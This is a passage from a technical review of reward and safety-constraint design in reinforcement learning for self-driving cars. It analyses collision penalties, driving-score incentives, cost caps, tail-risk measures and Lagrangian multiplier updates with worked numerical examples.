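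There is some support for the first suggestion. Jaeger and colleagues describe earlier work whose reward contained only penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. In traffic that reacts to the car, the best policy under such a reward is to stand still. The car learned to drive anyway, partly because it also learned to imitate recorded human driving. (It had another incentive as well, since the replayed traffic ran into any car that stood in its way.)

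The second suggestion helps more early in training than late. If a successful trip earns 10 points, driving scores better than parking only while the penalty is below ten times the number of successful trips per crash. That limit is 10 for a beginner that crashes on every other trip and 990 for a car that crashes on one trip in a hundred. The full penalty of 1.6 million falls below the limit only once the car completes more than 160,000 successful trips per crash. By then the car meets the standard the penalty was meant to enforce, and confirming this takes millions of kilometres of driving. Knox and colleagues propose the schedule but leave demonstrating it to future work.

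### A penalty of one point

Jaeger and colleagues take the opposite course and keep the collision penalty deliberately small. Their CaRL reward at each step is

r_t = RC_t × (product of the factors p_t) − T

RC_t is the percentage of the route that the car completes during the step. Each factor p_t lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the reward for that progress when the car breaks a softer rule. For example, the speeding factor falls from 1 to 0 as the car's speed rises from the limit to 8 km/h above it. T is 1 for a collision or a red-light violation. Both end the episode, as do leaving the road and several other failures for which T is 0. The researchers keep T small so that the reward doesn't discourage an untrained policy from driving.

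This reward fails the preference test because a car that crashes halfway collects 50 points and loses 1, for a score of 49, while a parked car scores 0. Jaeger and colleagues justify their design by a different standard, which is that the best possible trip under the reward should also be the best under CARLA's driving score. A complete route without infractions earns the highest score under both. But no trained car is perfect, and the two scores can rank imperfect cars differently even when they share the same best trip.

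In CaRL, the main deterrent to crashing is the loss of future points, which the discount factor reduces. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, a point ten seconds ahead counts for only 0.37 now. On a 1 km training route at 16.4 km/h, all future progress is worth about 4.6 discounted points, so with the collision penalty added, a crash loses the car about 5.6. Waiting one second loses it about 0.44. By this estimate, which isn't in the paper, the car gains by accepting a crash risk of up to 8 percent to avoid a one-second wait.

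CaRL's softer penalty for near misses makes such gambles less attractive. When a constant-speed forecast predicts a collision within one second, CaRL halves the reward for the next 50 seconds. The car then loses about as much reward as it would by waiting seven seconds, even if no crash follows. In tight gaps, this penalty probably does more to make the car wait than the one-point penalty for crashes.

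Ending the episode also deters collisions less when little reward remains. In the nuPlan simulator, each scene lasts 15 seconds, and a car can complete its route before the scene ends. Jaeger and colleagues found that the trained cars then drove aggressively and did too little to avoid collisions. They fixed this by reserving 60 of the 100 points for staying in the episode, spread equally over its steps. With this bonus, a crash forfeits more reward even though T is unchanged.

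The simple reward produced good results in CARLA for a learned policy. With 256 samples per update, the policy trained on it got a CARLA driving score of 21, while one trained on the reward from Roach, the older system that sometimes waited at green lights, got 34. With 1,024 samples, the scores were 38 and 2, because on many routes the car trained on Roach's reward got stuck in a habit of not driving. After 300 million steps, the simple reward reached 64, compared with 73 for a rule-based planner that had extra information about each scenario. The car trained on the simple reward hit other vehicles about a seventh as often as Roach did.

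This is only indirect evidence that heavy penalties are harmful, because Jaeger and colleagues never varied the collision penalty on its own. They attribute the failure of the Roach reward to the points it gives a stationary car for good position and orientation. Their experiments do show that a small explicit penalty can produce relatively few crashes when a crash also ends the episode.

### When stopping raises the score

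CARLA's driving score has the reverse fault, because a car can raise it by stopping partway through the route. *SimLingo* (2025) gives the score as the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor for each infraction. The factor is 0.8 for running a stop sign, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian.

Suppose a car hits another vehicle once per 2 km on average, at random, and drives on each time. Over x km it has x/2 crashes on average, and each takes away 40 percent of the score. The average factor is therefore exp(−0.4 · x/2), and the expected score is proportional to

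x · exp(−0.2x)

This expression peaks at 5 km. On a 10 km route, a car that stops there averages 18.4 points, while one that completes the route averages 13.5. A car that stops after 2 km averages 13.4, nearly the same as completing the route. Each further kilometre adds the same amount of progress, but the crashes in that kilometre reduce the whole score so far.

CARLA's long routes make the effect much larger. Jaeger and colleagues simulated a car that faces 90 scenarios in a row, has an 84 percent chance of handling each one, and loses 35 percent of its score at each failure. It averaged 0.6 points out of 100, even though it completed every route. The same assumptions imply that a car stopping for good after 17 scenarios would average about 7 points, roughly twelve times as many.

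In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) identified this "incentive to stop early" and calculated that the score peaks before the end of the route whenever the infraction coefficient is below 0.907. If that coefficient is the average factor per kilometre, the threshold corresponds to a route of about 10 km, the approximate length of CARLA's validation routes. The invented car's coefficient of 0.82 is well below the threshold, so it would score higher by stopping early.

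Zimmerlin and colleagues proposed a normalised driving score that still has a maximum of 100. On the validation routes, models that stopped after one kilometre scored much lower under it than before. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) uses the normalised score on those routes for the same reason, but keeps the official score on two other benchmarks.

The organisers of CARLA's public ranking have since changed their rule too. According to *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026), no system scored more than 6.8 points under version 2.0, and version 2.1 revises the infraction penalty to strongly encourage completing the route. Driving scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable, and a car may have scored low under the old rule partly because it kept driving.

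A score that doesn't reward early stops can also treat a crash as no worse than staying parked. The benchmark score of Distelzweig and colleagues is zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. Parking and crashing both score zero, so the indifference point is p = 0, where p is the probability of reaching the goal. Even a one percent chance of reaching the goal makes driving the better choice under this score.

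## What the number in a cap measures

A cap, like a collision penalty, has to be converted before anyone can judge it. Suppose a designer caps crashes at 0.01 per merge on a 150-metre ramp like the one Li and colleagues simulate. A policy at the cap crashes once in 100 merges, or once in 15 km of merging. If the same cap applied to each 5 km trip, it would allow one crash in 500 km.

Even the 15 km figure is hard to compare with road statistics, because a car spends little of its time merging. A car that merges once every 20 km would crash at a ramp about once in 2,000 km. To reduce that to one crash in 800,000 km, the designer would need a cap of 0.000025 per merge.

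### What one unit of cost stands for

Many caps cover other violations as well as crashes. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) uses a cap of 25 on trips of up to 1,000 steps in Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks. In the navigation tasks, each kind of violation adds 1 to the total for every step it lasts. If only one kind occurs, the cap allows violations on 2.5% of the steps in a full-length trip, or 12.5% in a trip that ends after 200 steps. One violation that lasts 25 steps counts the same as 25 separate one-step violations.

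The driving study *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* gives its baseline algorithms a cap of 0.2 at intersections without traffic lights. This does not mean a crash on every fifth trip. A collision costs 5, so the cap allows at most a 4% chance of one, and less if the car also has near misses. The cost includes a term for closeness, which starts when a vehicle or the road edge is within 3 metres and peaks at 1 metre. If the peak is 1, as the weight of that term suggests, a tenth of a second at that distance costs five times the cap. In practice, the cap therefore works mainly as a limit on near misses. (A cap of zero would avoid the conversion, but with some cost functions even ordinary driving has a cost.)

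What a cap allows also depends on how many decisions the policy makes per second. In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Leng, Yu and colleagues (2025) train their policy at five decisions a second and test it at ten. If every decision during a near miss adds a cost of 1, a two-second near miss costs 10 at the first rate and 20 at the second, even if the car drives identically. Later costs also shrink faster at the higher rate, because the same discount factor applies twice as often per second.

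### Which trips the average covers

A cap on expected cost limits the average cost over some mix of situations. In *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) take this average over the starting states. They suggest that a car could use one cap on an empty highway and another in a crowded city.

With a single cap, whether a policy passes can depend on the mix of trips. Suppose a policy crashes on 0.1% of trips in quiet traffic and 5% of trips in busy traffic. If a tenth of the trips are busy, the average crash rate is 0.59%, which meets a cap of 1%. If half are busy, the average is 2.55% and the policy fails, although it drives the same way. A developer could also bring a failing policy under the cap by adding easy trips to the simulation.

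In the intersection study, for example, the standard algorithm with one multiplier was trained under the cap of 0.2. With random destinations and traffic at 20 vehicles per kilometre, 12.4% of trips ended in a collision or a traffic violation. In left turns at 30 vehicles per kilometre, the share was 23.1%. A designer who cares about left turns has to cap them separately, or at least measure them separately.

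### From a trip total to a discounted cap

People usually state a limit as a total per trip, but most algorithms constrain a discounted total, in which later costs count less. If the expected cost d is spread evenly over T steps, each step has a cost of d/T, and the discounted total is

(d/T)(1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(T−1)) = d(1 − γ^T) / (T(1 − γ))

With d = 25, T = 1,000 and γ = 0.99, the discounted cap is 2.5. Entering 25 without converting it would in effect allow 250 violations per trip. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) uses this formula to convert a limit of unsafe actions on 10% of steps into a discounted cap of 10.

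The conversion fails when hazards cluster in one part of the trip. A crash at step 500 adds only 0.0066 times as much to the discounted cost as a crash at step 0. Twenty-five violations have a discounted cost of 22, almost nine times the cap of 2.5, if they occur in the first 25 steps, but only about 0.001 if they occur in the last 25.

Discounting hardly matters in a short merge, because a crash after ten decisions still counts as 0.90. For longer trips, the designer can give the cost its own discount factor, as Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do in *Risk-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Overtaking*. With a factor of 0.999, a crash at step 500 counts as 0.61, and a total of 25 per trip becomes a discounted cap of 15.8. But the algorithm must then predict costs much further ahead, which is harder to learn.

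Some algorithms also measure the discounted cost from states in the middle of a trip. The single-multiplier algorithm in the intersection study averages the predicted remaining cost over states stored from earlier driving. In the states just before a late crash, the cost of that crash is barely discounted. But the cap then limits the cost ahead of the car at a typical moment rather than the cost of a whole trip. Because of such differences, the safest check on any trained policy is to add up the undiscounted cost of complete test trips, as Tetteh and Fleming do.

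### What an average can hide

Suppose 1% of trips have a cost of 10 and the rest have a cost of zero. The mean is 0.1, so the policy easily meets a cap of 1, even though some trips have ten times that cost. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) gives these trips more weight by averaging only over a chosen worst share. The worst 5% of trips include all the high-cost ones, so their average is 0.01 × 10 / 0.05 = 2. The average over the worst 1% is 10.

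Tetteh and Fleming measured the cost of the worst 10% of trips for five standard algorithms, all of which limit only the mean cost. Each trained policy made 100 test trips. On one navigation task, the CPO algorithm had a mean cost of 19, below the cap of 25, but its worst tenth of trips averaged 139. It also earned a reward of only 2.9, while three other algorithms earned about 25, so the robot was ineffective and occasionally very unsafe. Across three navigation tasks, the mean cost of the worst tenth was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the cap.

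On another task, their own algorithm had a mean cost of 20, and its worst tenth of trips averaged 204. When costs cannot be negative, the worst tenth can average at most ten times the overall mean, and it reaches that limit only if all the cost falls in that tenth. The other nine tenths of trips therefore had practically no cost.

A tail measure such as CVaR is unnecessary unless some bad trips are worse than others, for example because the cost grows with impact speed or with the number of near misses. If the cost is 1 for a trip with a crash and 0 for any other trip, capping the average cost of the worst 5% of trips at 0.2 is the same as capping the crash rate at 1%.

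### An algorithm that caps the tail

Yang, Simão and colleagues, in *WCSAC*, put the cap on CVaR instead of the mean. The name stands for worst-case soft actor-critic, after a common algorithm in which one network, the actor, chooses actions and others, the critics, predict what will follow. The driving paper *GIN* (2022) sets out its steps. A safety critic predicts the mean of the remaining discounted cost for each possible action, and also its variance. Assuming that the cost follows a normal distribution, the algorithm then estimates the average of the worst share α as

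CVaR ≈ mean + k × standard deviation, with k = φ(Φ⁻¹(α)) / α

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹(α) is the value below which a share α of it lies. The factor k is 0 when α covers all outcomes, 1.75 for the worst 10%, 2.06 for the worst 5% and 2.67 for the worst 1%. The actor learns to maximise predicted reward minus a multiplier times this CVaR, and the multiplier adjusts itself to meet the cap.

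WCSAC penalises actions with unpredictable costs. Suppose staying behind a truck and cutting in front of it both have a mean cost of 0.1, but the standard deviation is 0.1 for staying behind and 1 for cutting in. An algorithm that caps the mean treats the two as equally costly. With α at 5%, WCSAC estimates their costs at 0.31 and 2.16.

The normal distribution is a poor model of rare disasters. The table applies the formula to the earlier example, in which 1% of trips have a cost of 10.

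| Worst share of trips | True average cost | Estimate from the normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 1 | 1.85 |
| 5% | 2 | 2.15 |
| 1% | 10 | 2.75 |

The estimate is too high for the worst 10% and much too low for the worst 1%, where a designer most needs it to be accurate. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, a later paper on the method by Yang, Simão and colleagues, acknowledges that the normal approximation may underestimate the cost. It offers an alternative, quantile regression, in which the critic predicts several points of the distribution directly, and the resulting policies are more cautious.

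Quantiles can miss rare disasters too. Tetteh and Fleming's algorithm predicts 16 evenly spaced quantiles, and the highest is the cost that 96.9% of outcomes do not exceed. In the example, that cost is zero, so even a perfectly accurate critic would predict zero cost at all 16 quantiles. The problem shrinks as the car approaches the danger, because the chance of a disaster from there is much higher than 1%.

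Errors in the critic also affect the multiplier. According to *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026), if WCSAC's critic underestimates the tail early in training, the penalty stays too small and the policy violates the constraint. The paper's algorithm instead adjusts the multiplier using the costs of actual trips.

### Choosing the tail share

The designer of a CVaR constraint has to set both a cap and a tail share, and neither means much without the other. Moving a cap of 25 from the mean to the average of the worst 10% makes the requirement up to ten times stricter. A mean below 2.5 guarantees that the worst 10% average less than 25, so an ordinary cap on the mean can enforce a tail limit, but it may be much stricter than necessary.

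Measuring a smaller share of the worst trips also requires more test trips. In 100 trips, the worst 10% is ten trips, but the worst 1% is a single trip, so one lucky or unlucky trip decides the result. The tester needs 1,000 trips to base an estimate of the worst 1% on ten of them.

Researchers sometimes choose the share that gives the best results. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) runs WCSAC with a share of 90% because that setting performed best on reward and cost. A share of 90% is nearly the same as using the mean. Choosing it this way is reasonable for a benchmark, but the share then no longer reflects how bad the worst trips may be.

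*A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* tests the tail share in driving. Its policy maximises the average of the worst 25% of predicted reward totals, which are low when the car crashes or makes slow progress, rather than capping the tail of the cost. The researchers tried shares from 10% to 100%. Smaller shares generally reduced violations, but when the share was too small, the car treated normal traffic as highly dangerous and froze. At 100%, it had more violations. They chose 25% as a compromise.

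They also compared an ordinary policy with a tail-averse one, both without the full system's safety filter. Over three training runs with random destinations, 15.2% of trips ended in a violation under the ordinary policy and 10.1% under the tail-averse one. The success rate rose from 78.9% to 89.4%, and the average speed hardly changed. In dense left-turn traffic, violations fell from 28.5% to 15.5%. The tail-averse policy also learned from predictions of the whole range of rewards, so its focus on the worst quarter may explain only part of the gain.

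A tail cap can also be out of reach. Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds of stricter constraint to bring the average for the worst tenth of trips below 25 on a navigation task with many hazards. As the penalties grew, the reward fell towards zero, but the worst tenth still averaged more than about 130. The robot may have stopped pursuing its goal while still among the hazards, since its worst trips had long stretches of violations. A car that stops too close to another vehicle would have the same problem if every step it spent there counted towards the cap.

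On tasks where a robot had to run within a speed limit, several methods met the tail cap and kept a high reward. Tetteh and Fleming attribute the difference to how often a trip is both safe and successful. A designer can check this rate before setting a tail cap. With one of their navigation policies, only 7% of trips stayed within the cap.

### A limit in every state

CVaR still averages over trips, so a policy can meet a tail cap yet be unsafe every time it starts from one particular situation. Ma and colleagues cap the expected discounted cost at d for each starting state separately, so good behaviour on an open road can't compensate for bad behaviour at a junction.

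No policy can meet such a limit in every state. A car that travels at 20 metres per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop, so it will hit a stationary obstacle 30 metres ahead unless it can steer around it. Ma and colleagues call such states infeasible and apply the limit only to the other states.

Their algorithm replaces the single multiplier with a neural network that gives each state its own value, λ(s). The policy learns to maximise

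E[ v(s) − λ(s)(v_C(s) − d) ]

where v(s) is the expected reward from state s and v_C(s) the expected cost. As in the highway work of Fischer and colleagues, λ(s) falls to zero in easy states, where the policy pursues reward alone, and grows without limit in infeasible ones, where the policy settles for the least costly behaviour available. In practice someone must decide what counts as infinite, and Ma and colleagues chose a threshold of 2 for their robots.

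The algorithm was tested on two robot tasks with a limit of unsafe actions on 10% of steps, and a trip counted as dangerous if it exceeded that share. On the first task, 3 of 100 test trips were dangerous, compared with 52 to 73 for three algorithms that cap the average. On the second, 8 were dangerous, compared with 47 to 77. The new algorithm earned less reward on both tasks (17.1 against 18.8 to 25.7 on the first). But it also took unsafe actions on only about 6% of steps, while most of the others were at or above the 10% limit. With a stricter cap, the others would probably have had fewer dangerous trips too, so the experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of state-level limits.

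Ma and colleagues also prove, under strong convexity assumptions, that state-level limits earn at least as much reward as a cap on the average. But they also prove that, if all starting states are feasible, every policy that meets the state-level limits meets the average cap. In the ideal case, the best reward under state-level limits can therefore at most equal the best reward under the average cap.

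In *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) present an algorithm that maximises reward in states from which the car can stay safe. In all other states, it only tries to get back to such states.

### State-level limits at intersections

Leng and colleagues tested a state-level limit in driving. Their cost is based on collisions predicted over the next few moments and grows with speed, so their threshold of 0.05 isn't a crash probability. During training, only the part of the predicted cost above 0.05 counts, so safe states can't offset dangerous ones. Before the car acts, the system checks the predicted cost of the chosen action. If it is above 0.05, the system adjusts the acceleration and steering in small steps until the predicted cost falls below 0.05 or it has made 50 adjustments.

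The researchers trained each algorithm five times in simulated traffic and tested it on 500 trips each for left turns, right turns and going straight. Adding the state-level limit to a plain soft actor-critic cut the average collision rate from 15.2% to 7.6%. Average speed fell from 9.4 to 8.9 metres per second, and the share of trips that timed out rose only from 1.5% to 1.7%. On left turns, collisions fell less, from 20.4% to 13.2%, and timeouts rose more, from 0.4% to 2.6%.

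Improving the network reduced collisions even more than adding the limit did. With an attention mechanism, which lets the policy focus on the most relevant vehicles, the collision rate fell to 4.3% without the limit and 1.6% with it. Leng and colleagues think that better scene understanding helped the critic recognise risky actions, which matters because a threshold on predicted cost depends on accurate predictions.

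The evidence for separate multipliers is weaker. The 2026 intersection study compared Ma and colleagues' algorithm, which uses separate multipliers, with the standard single-multiplier algorithm, both with a cap of 0.2. With random destinations, separate multipliers led to 13.6% violations and 22.1% timeouts, compared with 12.4% and 13.1% for a single multiplier. In dense left turns, violations were about equal, at 22.3% with separate multipliers and 23.1% with one. The study found no safety gain from separate multipliers, but success rates varied too much between runs, by 10 to 18 percentage points, to establish that separate multipliers are worse.

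### Short-term and long-term limits together

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, combine a cap on expected cost with a check on the near future. Rules about speed, heading and time to collision classify each state as safe or unsafe. A network then learns to output a positive number B when any of the next five states would be unsafe, and zero or less otherwise. With b as the cap on expected cost, the policy maximises

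J_R − λ_long(J_C − b) − λ_short · B

so each limit has its own multiplier. The long-term multiplier responds to costs that build up over the trip, and the short-term one to danger just ahead.

If a step lasts a tenth of a second, five steps cover half a second. A car at 80 km/h travels 11 metres in that time but needs about 50 metres to stop when braking at 5 metres per second squared. A check for collisions alone would come too late, so the designer has to rely on the time-to-collision rule for earlier warning. The designer must choose the thresholds in those rules as carefully as the cap.

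Hu and colleagues trained their policy on 20 random road maps in MetaDrive and tested it on 20 others. Each collision or lane departure added 1 to a trip's cost. The policy reached its destination on 91% of trips, with an average cost of 1.31. The same learning algorithm with only a cap on expected cost succeeded on 63% of trips, with an average cost of 2.56. The version with separate multipliers for each state succeeded on 68%, with an average cost of 3.29. The comparison favours the combined limits, but the paper's list of settings omits the cap b, though it gives the starting values of both multipliers. An average cost of 1.31 means more than one collision or lane departure per trip, which is far from acceptable on a real road.

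The combined limits did not reduce cost everywhere. At roundabouts, their average cost was 0.88, compared with 0.60 for Zhang and colleagues' method, which puts a fixed penalty on excess cost in each state. Their success rate was higher, at 94% compared with 72%. Hu and colleagues attribute the extra collisions to the car's caution, because other vehicles ran into it while it waited to give way. A check on whether the car's next states are safe can miss this danger if it assumes that the traffic behind will stop.

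Liu and colleagues limit the cost of each planned highway manoeuvre. Their system simulates many possible overtaking manoeuvres in a learned model of traffic and discards those whose predicted total cost exceeds a budget. It carries out only the first action of the best remaining plan and then plans again. Low cost on one trip therefore can't offset a dangerous plan on another. However, the budget limits only predicted cost, so a dangerous plan can pass if the model wrongly predicts what another driver will do.

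## How training turns a cap into a changing weight

Some algorithms adjust the multiplier λ automatically. They raise it after a batch of trips whose cost is above the cap and lower it after a batch whose cost is below the cap. The policy takes time to respond to each change, so the car tends to drive unsafely at first and too timidly later.

### One round of training

A Lagrangian method repeats four steps:

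1. Drive a batch of trips with the current policy.
2. Average the total reward and the total cost over the batch.
3. Adjust the policy slightly so that reward minus λ times cost goes up.
4. Set λ to max(0, λ + α(measured cost − d)), where α is the step size.

The floor at zero prevents a negative λ, which would reward the car for hazards. Existing algorithms such as PPO need only small code changes to work this way, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes.

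Take an invented merging car whose cost counts near misses, with a cap of 1 per trip. Suppose that a policy trained to the end with a fixed λ would have 5 − 2λ near misses per trip, or none once λ exceeds 2.5. The right λ is therefore 2. Suppose also that each round of training closes only half the gap between the car's present behaviour and that end point. With a starting λ of 0 and α = 0.25, training goes like this:

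| Round | λ | Near misses per trip | λ for the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 2.75 |
| 4 | 2.75 | 2.50 | 3.13 |
| 5 | 3.13 | 1.25 | 3.19 |
| 6 | 3.19 | 0.63 | 3.09 |
| 8 | 2.92 | 0.16 | 2.71 |
| 10 | 2.48 | 0.04 | 2.24 |
| 12 | 2.00 | 0.28 | 1.82 |
| 14 | 1.73 | 1.00 | 1.73 |

λ reaches the right value in round 3, but the car still has four near misses per trip because the policy has not caught up. λ therefore keeps rising, to 3.19. From round 6 to round 13 the car is under the cap and turns down gaps it could safely use. By then λ has fallen too far, and near misses climb back to 1.4 per trip in round 16 before the swings die away.

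The timid phase lasts longer than the unsafe one because cost can exceed the cap by any amount but can fall below it by at most d. Here λ can drop by at most 0.25 per round, however timid the car is, and a stricter cap would make it drop more slowly.

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explains these swings with control theory. The rule in step 4 adds up all past excesses. Engineers call this integral control, and a badly tuned integral controller oscillates. In one of the paper's experiments with a simulated robot, the cost and λ swung throughout training, with λ lagging the cost by a quarter of a cycle.

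Crashes during training in a simulator harm nobody, so the swings matter for driving mainly because they make the car's final behavior depend on when training stops. In the invented run, the car drives too cautiously if training stops at round 8 and exceeds the cap if it stops at round 16, even though every setting is the same.

### Starting value, step size, clamp and noise

Starting at the right λ doesn't prevent the overshoot. If the merging car starts with λ = 2, it meets the cap in round 4 instead of round 6, but λ still climbs to 3.63 while the policy adjusts. Starting at 10 is much worse, because λ needs at least 32 rounds to fall to 2, and the car learns to merge while cost outweighs almost everything else.

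With α = 0.05, λ approaches 2 without overshooting, but the car still has 1.4 near misses per trip in round 20. With α = 0.5, λ peaks at 5.25, the car stays under the cap for ten rounds, and the later swings never die out. Theory supports a small α. According to Stooke and colleagues, proofs that the method converges have relied on λ changing more slowly than the policy, which implies that training may produce many unsafe policies before it converges. *Lagrangian Methods*, from the documentation of the software library OmniSafe, warns that a large starting λ or step size can lead to low reward, and that otherwise the policy may violate the constraint.

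A published value of α means little without the units of the cost and the exact update rule. *Lagrangian Methods*, from the documentation of another library, SafePO, gives an example with a cap of 25, a starting λ of 0.001 and a step size α of 0.035. If a batch has an average cost of 50, the plain rule raises λ to 0.876 in one update. Some programs instead pass the excess through Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step by the size of recent ones, as in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026). With the same α, Adam's first step would be about 0.035 whether the measured cost was 26 or 250. In this example, that is 25 times smaller than the plain rule's step.

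Many programs also clamp λ at an upper limit. A clamp of 2.5 would shorten the merging car's timid phase from eight rounds to six. A clamp of 1.5 would leave the car with two near misses per trip forever, because λ could never reach the weight the cap requires. The cap would then have no effect, and the clamp would act as a fixed penalty weight. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets the clamp separately for each of its robot and grid environments, using training tasks.

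Noise in the measured cost also makes λ swing. At the junction with a 0.3% cap on crashes, a batch of 100 trips contains no crash 74% of the time even if the policy is exactly at the cap. λ drifts down after each of these batches and jumps after a batch with a crash. Even with 10,000 trips per batch, the measured crash rate is typically off by 18%. Because λ can't fall below zero, noise also biases it upward when a policy is safely below the cap and the right λ is zero.

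Algorithms that learn from stored experience usually estimate cost with a neural network. Errors in these estimates can keep the penalty too small, as with WCSAC. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (Cheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) adds that they can make λ fluctuate or drift.

### When no policy can meet the cap

Suppose other drivers cause 1.2 near misses per trip whatever the merging car does. The car then cannot meet the cap of 1, so λ grows by 0.05 every round of training. After 1,000 rounds, λ is about 50, and progress hardly counts compared with near misses. If waiting at the top of the ramp produces slightly fewer near misses than merging, the car learns to wait there.

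A cap that a trained policy could meet can have the same effect if the policy can't meet it early in training. λ rises while the car still merges badly, and the car stops merging, as it can under a heavy fixed penalty. The warning sign in a training log is a λ that keeps rising while the cost stays flat.

λ recovers slowly after the developer corrects the cap. If the developer loosens the cap to 1.4 after those 1,000 rounds, λ falls by only 0.05 per round and takes another 960 rounds to return to 2. Clamping λ at 5 would cut that to 60 rounds. This faster recovery is the best argument for a clamp, provided the developer sets it well above any weight the car could reasonably need.

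When there are several caps, an unattainable one can also interfere with the others. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) train a driving model under three caps and rescale the multipliers so that they and the weight on reward sum to one. If one multiplier keeps growing, its share approaches one and every other share approaches zero. Girgis and colleagues warn that a single infeasible constraint can completely stop progress on the rest.

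### Scaling the update

A λ of 50 also makes the policy update itself 50 times as sensitive to cost, which can wreck a network in a few steps. SafePO's example therefore divides the combined signal by 1 + λ:

(A_R − λA_C) / (1 + λ)

The advantages A_R and A_C measure how much better or worse an action turned out than expected, in reward and in cost respectively. At λ = 1 the two count equally, and at λ = 9 reward has a weight of 0.1 and cost 0.9. The division adds no setting and leaves the best policy for a given λ unchanged. If the cap is unattainable, though, the weight on reward still shrinks towards zero.

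Stooke and colleagues also make the update independent of the units of reward and cost. In the version later researchers adopted, the program multiplies the cost gradient by the ratio of the reward gradient's length to the cost gradient's length, so that both affect the update equally when λ = 1. This makes settings easier to reuse across tasks, but λ can no longer be read as an exchange rate, such as seconds of waiting per crash.

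### PID control

The main remedy of Stooke and colleagues is to replace the running sum with three terms, as in the PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controllers common in industry:

λ = max(0, K_P · e + K_I · I + K_D · D)

Here e is the current excess of cost over the cap, and I is the sum of past excesses, which the program keeps at zero or above. D is the rise in cost since the previous measurement, or zero if the cost fell. The proportional term adds weight as soon as the cost exceeds the cap and removes it when the excess is gone. The derivative term responds to a rising cost before it reaches the cap, though Stooke and colleagues caution that this term may be prone to instability.

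With K_P = 0.5, K_I = 0.25 and K_D = 0, the merging car is under the cap for four rounds instead of eight, and from round 8 its near misses stay within 0.2 of the cap. However, this method requires setting three gains instead of one step size and, in common software, smoothing factors and a delay for the derivative.

Two later methods also add weight in proportion to the current excess. Cheng and colleagues use an augmented Lagrangian, which adds ρ times the excess to the weight λ, where ρ is an extra setting. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) also divides this added weight by the squared length of the cost gradient, so the correction is gentler and less likely to overshoot where a small change in the policy has a large effect on cost.

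### Disturbance rejection

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, a different team from SafeRL-Kit's) uses a newer technique, active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), to change the PID rule in two ways.

One change is to use a moving target that starts at the car's current cost and falls smoothly to the cap. If the cost starts at 65 with a cap of 25, and the tightening speed c_r is 0.1 per update, the target is about 54 after ten updates and 27 after fifty. λ changes according to the gap between the car's cost and this target, so a high starting cost no longer produces a huge λ.

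The other change is an observer, a small calculation that estimates the part of the change in cost that λ does not account for. For example, the cost may be rising because the last batch had heavier traffic or because the policy has learned to drive faster. The rule adds this estimate to λ. The expanded formula has the same three terms as PID, measured from the moving target, plus a correction for the target's motion.

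The method has four settings: c_r, two gains called k_ap and k_ad, and the observer's gain. The program calculates a lower limit for the observer's gain from recent costs. Zhang and colleagues prove that above this limit the observer tracks disturbances more accurately than integral control, but for the proof they model training as a simple control system with bounded disturbances.

### What robot benchmarks measured

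The quantitative results for these update rules come from simulated robots. Some have wheels, and some tasks have "car" in their names, but none of the tasks involves roads or other drivers.

The broadest comparison is *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025), first released as *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The study used 2,480 training runs on eight tasks. For each task, it tested 25 fixed values of λ between 0.1 and 10. It then compared the best fixed value for a given cap with the plain rule and with PID, with ten runs of each.

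No method was best in every case. The plain rule kept the average cost within the cap in 12 of 16 combinations of task and cap, while PID and the fixed λ each did so in 9. On a task where the robot drives to a goal past hazards, with a cap of 10, the plain rule had a return of 6.6 and a cost of 9.1, while PID had a return of 22.3 but a cost of 27.5. On a box-pushing task with a cap of 25, PID had the highest return and was the only one of the three to meet the cap.

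This is weak evidence against PID because Spoor and colleagues tried only one set of gains. Their integral gain was 0.0001, while the plain rule's step size was 0.035, so PID may have reacted too slowly.

The fixed values show how sensitive the outcome is to λ. On one task, the sweep identified a λ for a cap of 25, but training with it again produced a cost of 4.75. On another, ten runs with the same λ had an average return of −2,602 with a standard deviation of 6,697, so a designer who knew the right λ could still get a useless policy from a single run.

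Stooke and colleagues reported that PID gave the best results to date on a standard set of robot tasks and was less sensitive to its settings. *Saute RL* (2022) partly contradicts this, finding no significant difference between PID and the plain rule even after a lot of tuning. On a wheeled-robot task, PID had a lower average cost than the plain rule (13.7 against 16.7) but a higher cost at the 99th percentile of trips (83 against 64).

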